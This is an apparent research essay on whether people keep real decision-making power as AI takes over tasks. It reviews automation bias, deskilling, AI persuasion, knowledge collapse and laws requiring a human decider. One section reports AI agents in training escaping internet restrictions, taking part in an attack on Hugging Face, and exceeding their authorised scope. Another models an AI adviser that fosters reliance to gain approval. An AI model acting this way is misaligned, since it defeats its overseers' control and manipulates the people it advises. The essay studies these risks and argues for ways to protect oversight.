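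| Performance on messy tasks | Agents do nearly as well when people judge the whole result as when software scores it | The gap stays wide |
| Spending | Ordinary firms and councils let agents commit large sums without prior approval | Most agents prepare decisions that a person approves |
| Liability | Insurers cover major decisions for which no named person answers | Courts and insurers insist on a responsible person |
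| Public and corporate seats | Legislatures change the law so that software can hold office | AI seats remain few, advisory or easy to outvote |

Several of these indicators could conflict. AI agents might quietly take over spending while laws stayed the same, so counting AI ministers would be falsely reassuring. An organisation could detect this by recording, for each major decision, who first proposed the winning option and whether anyone considered an option that no AI system had suggested. Samruk-Kazyna could also publish how its board voted. If SKAI never casts the deciding vote but the board adopts whatever SKAI's analysis supports, SKAI's influence will have come more from its analysis than from its board seat.

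## Whether people who keep a formal say still decide

If the directors of Samruk-Kazyna always voted for whatever SKAI's analysis supported, they would keep their legal power to choose something else but would hardly be using it. Directors may accept a recommendation they had grounds to reject, or approve it because they have no time to read it. Its analysis may persuade them, or the option they would have preferred may have been excluded before the papers reached them. Researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others, and mostly among doctors, programmers and survey participants.

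### What the last word adds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people and AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems behind this finding, a person made the final decision after seeing an algorithm's advice. This gives reason to doubt a defence often made of human oversight, that a person who reviews an AI system's output and can change or reject it will keep the good advice and throw out the bad.

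The average loss was 0.23 standard deviations, but the result depended on who was better at the task. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
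| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who know more about birds than the AI does can also tell when to ignore it, while people who are poor at spotting fake reviews cannot. The hotel result also shows that participants used their final say. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 73%, which is higher than their actual score. They must have overruled the AI in some cases, and they were wrong to do so more often than they were right.

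Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Only 171 comparisons support the second figure, because few experiments test the AI by itself. AI agents also found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the new papers hardly overlap with the old ones and show the same pattern. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of a task, which mildly favours dividing the work over having a person check all of it.

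Doctors can perform worse when they ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that AI advice improved physicians' diagnoses in a 2026 trial, whether it came before or after their own opinion. But the physicians and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

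### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

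| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the evidence and had the authority to disagree, yet even the very experienced ones got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. They had good reason to think the product was more accurate than it was, because one that was wrong 30% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of getting ten cases in a row right.

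Other studies find much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate and could change their minds. They changed their judgement to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such errors more common, though it seemed to make them larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial run by the system's own developers, in which a right answer became a wrong one after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations.

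The mammogram percentages cover only cases in which the suggestion was wrong, whereas the lung trial counted every case, so the figures conflict less than they appear to. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and its users accept half of its mistakes, the harm appears in only 0.5% of cases. A low rate of harm may therefore show only that the system is usually right, not that anyone would notice if it became less accurate.

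*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in ordinary practice in which physicians wrote much the same notes whether or not they had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. The physicians therefore probably did not copy the assessments wholesale, although a recommendation can influence a decision without changing how a doctor writes it up.

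Councillors may be more exposed to automation bias than radiologists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check, and a councillor cannot tell that a forecast of patient numbers is wrong just by looking at it. An explanation might not protect her either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't prevent this, although Vaccaro and colleagues found in *AutoAnalysis* that people gained more from AI that explained its advice.

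### More proposals than people can read

Reviewers may not have time to look for mistakes they would otherwise catch. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program's code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

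The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 146 |
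| No person reviewed | 11 | about 99 |

About nine times as many changes as before went through without a colleague looking at them. Reviewers had not become lazy, since they were commenting on more changes than before. Overload explains the increase better than blind trust in AI does, because a developer's AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as her other changes.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to a noticeable rise in repairs. The company may have lost little by reviewing less, especially since automated reviewers took over much of the work. But these measures would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets, and developers chose when to start using the tools, so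 the study is better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests made with AI without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that changes with traces of AI were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get human review. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor instead of counting every change equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of it.

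A council could run into the same problem without delegating any decisions. A three-hour meeting with 12 agenda items allows 15 minutes for each. If AI helps officials and residents put forward three times as many items, that falls to five minutes. Unlike a software company, a council has no automated tests to catch what the councillors miss.

### Changing the deciders' minds

A councillor who has time to question an AI system may end up agreeing with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again.

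The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

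AI seemed to win mainly by saying more. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

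The effect extended to charitable donations. Participants in the fourth experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about people's lasting opinions but less so about votes, since a council may vote minutes after a discussion and live with the result for years.

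Participants heard only one persuader at a time and had nothing to lose by changing their answer. A councillor would hear from opponents, who could also use AI, and would have to defend her vote to residents. Being persuaded is also part of deciding well. A councillor who drops her plan because somebody shows her that the site floods has lost nothing. But she should worry that she might have changed her mind just as readily if the claim had been false.

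### Options that never arrive

Boudreaux argues in the RAND interview that people would no longer be in charge once AI had shaped all the options they saw, however freely they chose among them. He reports no experiment testing this. On the related subject of automation bias, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. A shortlist that leaves out a good option makes errors of omission more likely.

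If the system that narrowed the clinic's possible plots from twelve to three had dropped the one residents would have liked best, the councillors could still argue for hours, reject the system's first choice and pick the better of the other two. An observer would see a lively, independent council and miss the effect of the shortlist.

Researchers could measure this by giving some groups all twelve plots and other groups only the shortlist. If the groups with the full list often chose a plot that the system had cut, the shortlist would be determining much of the outcome. Human planners also shorten lists, and may do it badly, so a fair experiment would also include groups given a planner's shortlist.

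### AI systems as members of the group

An AI system with a seat on a council would be one member among several, and the human members would also influence one another. Studies that pair one person with one system cannot show how such a group would work, but researchers have begun to put people and AI agents in the same group.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups with different shares of AI agents had to agree on a description, and researchers measured how far people and agents each moved towards the other's wording. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI, but less so when agents made up a large share of the group. If the same happened on a council, human members would be less sceptical of AI when it held a large share of the seats.

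The experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) involved less discussion. It put 240 people in 24 rooms of 20 players, with 5, 10 or 15 agents in each room, and everyone repeatedly chose a road. Agents and people reacted to the same warning in opposite ways, so agents that all react alike could change what a group does without talking to anyone. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) extends this kind of research to bargaining. Agreeing on a description and choosing a road are both very different from a binding vote on something the members care about, so we can still largely only guess how AI seats would affect such votes.

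### Reliance that grows with use

Even a careful study of one decision would miss how habits form over hundreds. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, a resident who wants to save a forest but is short of time asks an AI system to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, the system has disempowered her, even though she could have written the comment herself.

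Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of the total, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software. A Claude model rated the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of human ones more than 95% of the time. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

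In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the ones with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. An AI system that learned from such ratings could therefore learn to make people depend on it. Adam Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University, builds a model around this possibility. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, imagines an adviser that can only talk and whose reward is the user's approval. The share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes from one round to the next:

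ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. An adviser can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does. In Oberman's numerical example, reliance doesn't fade within a session, and the less helpful message lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 points now. It also raises ε by 0.01 at first, which adds 0.01 points in every later round because users who defer more also approve more. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. The gain adds up to 0.097 points over 14 later rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and to 0.102 over 15, which is more. The adviser's best strategy therefore changes when a session goes from 15 rounds to 16, even though the adviser and its reward stay the same.

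Oberman measures the harm with a disempowerment index, which is what the person could have secured alone at the start minus what she can now expect to get while relying on the adviser. The index is negative if the adviser has made her better off. It has three parts, shown here with invented numbers for a council that could have secured 100 units of benefit for its town at the start.

| Part of the index | Example | Amount |
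|---|---|---|
| What the adviser's past influence has cost | Without the adviser, the council could now secure only 90 | 10 |
| What the council can no longer guarantee | With the worst possible advice, it could be sure of only 60 | 30 |
| Credit for the help it actually gets | With the advice it receives, it can expect 105 | −45 |
| Disempowerment index | 100 − 105 | −5 |

By this measure the council has gained 5 units but lost 40 units of what it could once guarantee for itself, and it is better off only while the adviser continues to help. These numbers illustrate Pettit's point about the kindly master. A council could be rightly satisfied with its adviser and still be in a weak position if somebody replaced the adviser or changed its instructions.

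The model is purely theoretical and includes only one user and one adviser. It leaves out people who hear the advice and then form a different plan of their own, as good decision-makers often do. Testing whether reliance on real AI systems grows in this way would require experiments that follow the same people for months.

### What a low rate of overruling means

Boudreaux suggests in the RAND interview that one warning sign is how often people override AI recommendations. The rate is easy to record, but a low one can reflect good judgement, since it is often sensible to follow an adviser that is usually right. People who overruled the AI on hotel reviews, for example, would have done better to follow it. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that deference is not disempowering in itself. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that the system has improved. If a system's error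 rate drops from 10% to 2%, a perfect reviewer will overrule it 80% less often.

AI can also give people more to contribute to a decision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI adoption was associated with a rise in code changes that was largest among managers, at about 86%, perhaps because it let people who had written little code take part again. A councillor with no training in planning could ask a system to explain a traffic model, then ask officials a question she couldn't have thought of before. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap, persuasive AI might help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals. Councillors who had gained such abilities might overrule their AI adviser less often because they had asked it better questions first.

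Imagine two councils that each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and each overrule 20.

| | Attentive council | Inattentive council |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled in total | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 16 | 0 |
| Sound recommendations overruled | 4 | 20 |

Both councils overrule 2% of recommendations, but only the attentive one checks them. The inattentive one might overrule whichever recommendations a local newspaper criticises. An outsider can't tell the two councils apart, because nobody knows in advance which 20 recommendations are wrong.

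Planting known errors would avoid this problem. Airports test luggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. For a council, an independent office could prepare 50 recommendations, each containing a definite mistake, such as patient numbers swapped between two sites, and mix them with others it had checked and found sound. The councillors would review them all in the usual way, and the office would withdraw the planted ones before anyone acted on them. If the two councils behaved as before, the attentive council would reject about 40 of the 50 and the inattentive council would reject about one.

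The office would also have to count how many sound recommendations the councillors rejected. A council that rejected 80% of the planted errors and 80% of everything else would be suspicious of AI without being able to tell good advice from bad. Planting more errors would give a more precise estimate of how many the council catches. A council that caught 40 out of 50 would probably have a true rate of between about 66% and 90%, but one that caught four out of five could have a rate from 28% to over 99%. Councils that make few decisions would need practice cases to get a useful result.

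Councillors who know that the test is under way may read more carefully than usual, so the office should spread the planted errors over many months and keep the normal workload. It could test for persuasion by having the system argue for the planted errors. It could also leave a strong plot off a practice shortlist and see whether anybody asks about it, because an override rate would not show whether councillors notice missing options.

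Planted errors cannot show whether a council is making its own choice between a clinic and a swimming pool, because neither option is a mistake. For such choices, councillors could write down their preferences and reasons before they see the AI's analysis. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. The notes would show how often the analysis changed councillors' minds, and residents could ask them what had changed and why.

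## Whether human decision-making can be protected or restored

A council that caught only one of 50 errors planted in its AI adviser's work would know that it had stopped checking that work. It could fix this fairly easily if its planners could still compare clinic sites themselves, but not if the last planner able to do so had retired. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that showing people have little influence now does not show that they have lost every realistic way of regaining it. People could also lose the last realistic way of regaining influence while living long and prosperous lives.

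In the RAND interview, Boudreaux names three obstacles to restoring human decision-making. AI systems that were in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many decision-making bodies would be costly and complicated. Of these obstacles, researchers have begun to measure only the loss of skills.

### Skills that people stop using

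Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the task that kept it in practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

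The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

A Norwegian trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

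| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change between the first phase and the last in either group. This is encouraging, but the result for experienced doctors is also consistent with a drop from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

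Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having AI help, then recover once the AI is gone. These doctors had all learned to do colonoscopies without AI and went on doing them every week. A council that chooses one clinic site a decade gets far less practice, and its younger planners may never have compared sites without AI.

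People can revive a skill if somebody has preserved it. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. Textbooks and experienced navigators were still available. Recovery would be much harder if AI had also reduced everyone's knowledge.

### A tipping point in shared knowledge

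*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how accurate AI advice could reduce the general knowledge people share. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. A person who studies her own case learns about both, and a little of what she learns adds to the general knowledge everybody shares. But she studies mainly to solve her own problem, so she studies less if an AI system gives her accurate advice about it. Her decision may improve, but the people who come after her inherit less general knowledge.

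General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the stock of it, L is what the community learns in one period and Σ² is how fast the world changes, then the next period's stock is:

X(next) = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + L))

Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and the stock of general knowledge is 5. The community must learn 5 units each period to keep the stock steady. If AI advice reduces learning to 3, the stock falls to about 4.4. People then have less general knowledge to combine with case knowledge, which makes case knowledge worth less, so they study even less.

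This need not end in collapse, because a smaller stock takes less learning to maintain. When very little knowledge is left, halving the stock reduces the learning needed to maintain it to about a quarter of what it was, and reduces the reward for studying by about 29%. If people respond by cutting their learning to less than a quarter, the stock keeps shrinking, but if they keep learning more than that, it recovers. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, which means that people study about 4% less when the reward falls by 1%.

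When the elasticity is above 4, the community's stock of general knowledge has a tipping point. A stock above that point settles at a high level, and a stock below it shrinks towards zero. More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the stock collapses wherever it started. When the elasticity is below 4, AI still reduces general knowledge but does not cause this collapse.

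Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that, if a trap exists, a regulator should first suppress AI advice until people have rebuilt the stock, then allow advice up to a fixed level of accuracy. The moratorium works only if the stock is still above the tipping point that would apply without any AI advice. Below that point, even a total ban would not restore it. In very large communities that have a tipping point, the best long-run accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain, so a regulator aiming for it would have little room for error.

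Such a policy would give people worse advice now, mostly for the benefit of later generations. They could get around it by using uncapped AI from another country, so the cap would probably not survive without international agreement. Compulsory training looks easier to defend. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it where people must keep learning, as in professions with mandatory training.

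The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strongly people cut their learning. Its basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption, knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero, and AI could prevent the decline by greatly improving the sharing of human knowledge. AI may add most to general knowledge in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and least on questions such as what a town's residents will put up with.

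Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, also find a critical threshold, using a model they calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation. They assume that people need some ability in order to learn more, so those who have lost the most find it hardest to relearn. The two models' agreement is weaker support for a threshold than it seems, because both assume that losing ability or knowledge makes further learning harder or less rewarding.

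### Would AI systems give power back?

People can take a decision away from current AI systems without the systems' agreement. Boudreaux's first obstacle applies only after a trust-handoff, when nobody could stop the systems from refusing.

Some people who expect humans to hand decisions over to AI systems think the systems might later return them voluntarily. If people handed over power because an emergency left them no time to think, a system that shared their aims would have less reason to keep it once the emergency had passed. Human deciders may also be harder to manipulate, because a thief who stole a copy of an AI system could test thousands of arguments on it to find one that worked, which nobody can do to a president. The practical advice is to keep parliaments, courts and councils in place during a handoff so that somebody can take power back.

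Roman dictators are a human precedent. For centuries the republic appointed them for up to six months in an emergency, and they stepped down. Later, Sulla took the office with no time limit, and Julius Caesar accepted it for life. The early dictators went back to living among citizens who could punish them, whereas Sulla and Caesar had armies loyal to them. An AI system that nobody could stop would be more like Sulla, who resigned only when he chose to.

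Keeping institutions such as parliaments open is an inexpensive precaution, but it isn't enough to protect human decision-making. A parliament that spent twenty years commenting on AI proposals would get practice at judging plans but very little at making them. It would probably give up the hardest decisions first, because AI would help most with those, but legislators also learn the most from them. If the AI systems did well, nothing would reveal the legislators' loss of skill, and voters could reasonably ask why they were still paying for a parliament.

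### The price of taking AI out

If people spent ten hours on each of the 20,000 grant decisions that the research funder lets agents make every year, the funder would need 200,000 hours of work a year, or about 120 full-time staff. At £60,000 each, they would cost £7.2 million, about 7% of the funder's £100 million budget. The funder could afford this, but it might struggle to find 120 people who knew the field. If every funder, hospital and planning office tried to recruit at the same time, many of them would fail to find enough people.

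In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that institutions would have good reason not to pay for human expertise, because each visible crisis takes money and analysts away from long-term work. An institution that later wanted its experts back would have to fund them in competition with the next crisis and with AI. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss of human capacity becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people can contest AI decisions and the rules reserve some attention for high-impact problems. These dates depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sahoo proposes giving some institutions budgets that cannot be cut or redirected during a crisis. Taxpayers would then pay for experts who might seem idle for years, and a government worried about a rival state would be tempted to spend the money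 elsewhere.

Countries have given up technologies that were built into daily life. Leaded petrol disappeared from the world's filling stations in 2021, about half a century after rich countries began to phase it out. Drivers could switch because refineries made unleaded petrol. Taking decisions back from AI would similarly require trained people, so how hard that would be depends heavily on whether anyone has kept up the skills.

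### Laws that require a human decider

Some laws already keep people in certain decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank, for example, normally cannot let software alone refuse a loan. The law makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

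Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse their output, and stop them. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and helping judges to apply the law. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

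Like Article 22, California's 2026 ban on firing workers by AI alone requires a person to take part in the decision but lets AI recommend a dismissal. Italy's 2025 AI law is stricter about courts, where only judges may decide what the law means, how it applies, what the facts and evidence show, and what ruling to make.

| Rule | Who pays | Competition from those who do not comply |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that employ reviewers, and their customers | Limited, because rivals that serve people in the EU face the same rule, but a token review is cheaper than a real one |
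| AI Act, Article 14 | Developers, for the design, and users, for trained overseers | Limited within the EU, but firms elsewhere avoid the cost |
| California's ban | Employers, for managers' time | Employers could create new jobs in other states |
| Italy's rule | Taxpayers, and people who wait longer for a ruling | Very little, since few people can take their case to another country's courts |

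The AI Act's delay shows how competition can weaken a rule without anyone breaking it. The European Commission presented the delay as part of an effort to simplify rules and make European firms more competitive, although the technical standards that companies needed were also late.

None of these laws would prevent the council from letting an AI system choose the clinic's site. Article 22 protects individuals from automated decisions about them, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not obviously include the location of public buildings. The laws do more for a rejected borrower than for a town's collective agency. Italy's rule comes closest to protecting an institution, because it keeps judges in their posts, gives young lawyers a reason to train as judges, and leaves someone with the authority to reject an AI system's draft. But it cannot guarantee that judges will do more than sign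 those drafts.

### Minimum numbers and practice runs

Moon and Boudreaux propose protecting group decisions more directly. They recommend that policymakers consider setting a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on the field.

The number of AI seats such a minimum allows would depend on its wording. In a council of five that decides by majority, a rule that every decisive coalition must include at least one person would allow up to two AI seats. A rule that people must outnumber AI systems in every decisive coalition would allow only one, because two AI systems could win a vote with the support of one person. Neither rule would stop an AI system from controlling the council's shortlist.

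These rules would mainly slow a council's meetings, and a council has no rival to fear. A power company would have to employ more engineers and would pass the cost on to its customers, but a regulator could impose the same rule on every company in the country. Armies are the hardest case, because a side that waited for human agreement before intercepting a missile could lose to one that did not. A military threshold would probably last only if rival states also accepted it and could check one another's compliance.

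Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would mean maintaining human expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. An organisation that kept spare planners would have higher costs every year than a rival that dismissed them, and might see no benefit for decades. Banks are similarly tempted to hold too little capital, so regulators set minimum levels and coordinate them internationally. Reserves of human skill would probably need similar rules, or public funding.

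Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Auditors could find at a model's release that it narrows people's options, but not how ten years of use would affect their skills. Organisations would also have to track human participation over time, as Moon and Boudreaux advise.

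### Not building autonomous general AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes in his essay *Keep the Future Human* that nobody should develop AI that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence. This would avoid creating AI systems that refuse to return power. Developers could still make powerful tools that lack this combination. He would enforce the ban by limiting the computing power used to train and run AI systems and by making developers of dangerous systems legally liable.

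His reason is that competition would otherwise make people delegate against their wishes. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AI to make faster and better decisions. She adopts a similar system, its advice keeps proving good, and eventually she does little except approve it. Between companies or states, he thinks, a race to build such systems can end in only four ways:

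1. An agreement or an outside force stops it.
2. One competitor wins and stops the rest.
3. The competitors destroy each other's ability to continue.
4. Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre thinks that once others have committed to racing, no competitor feels able to stop alone. By his own argument, then, his proposal would fail if rivals ignored it. It needs governments to restrain companies, and the leading states to restrain one another. Much of the loss would fall on the companies, which would give up what could be their most profitable product, and on people who might have benefited from its discoveries, such as patients with diseases that less autonomous tools cannot help to cure.

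The proposal would be easier to check than a duty to have people review millions of decisions, because few companies have enough computing power to train the most capable systems. This advantage would shrink as developers learned to train such systems with less computing power. The proposal also protects against only one of Boudreaux's obstacles. A very accurate adviser that never acted by itself could comply with Aguirre's limits and still push a community past the tipping point in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

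### What OpenAI's pauses show

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped work that it had given, or planned to give, to AI systems. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks after discovering its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

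The pause on tool use is the clearest case of people taking back work they had delegated, because agents need tools to do much of what people ask of them. It is evidence against the claim that competition makes every pause impossible. OpenAI also gave up something of commercial value. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

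The pauses are much weaker evidence about a society that depends on AI. OpenAI owned the systems and could cut off their computing power. Its researchers had done much of the agents' work themselves only a year or two earlier, and could still use less capable models. No hospital or power station had to close during the pauses. A country might have to withdraw AI from services people needed every day, after the staff who once ran them had left. It would also have to notice the problem first. OpenAI's agents began their attack on 11 July, but the company did not find out they were responsible until 20 July.

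### What would show that recovery is possible

The most convincing evidence would come from organisations that had relied on AI for years, stopped using it for a while, and kept working. A town could try this with its planning decisions. Suppose an AI system handles 400 a month. When the town switches it off, staff handle 100 in the first month and increase their monthly total by 50 each month. They reach 400 a month in the seventh month, with 1,050 decisions waiting. If regular practice had let them start at 200, they would reach 400 in the fifth month, with 500 waiting. The town could then ask whether residents would accept that delay, and whether it should pay for more practice.

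Such a trial would have to test all three of Boudreaux's obstacles. The town would need to show that it could end the arrangement without the supplier's consent and keep its own records. Some of the staff should be people who have never done the work without AI, since eventually no other staff will be left. These staff should draw up their own shortlist of sites as well as choose from one, and independent planners should compare the quality of their decisions with that of earlier ones. To test how much the town loses by working without AI, the trial should last long enough for the delays to do harm while neighbouring towns keep using it.

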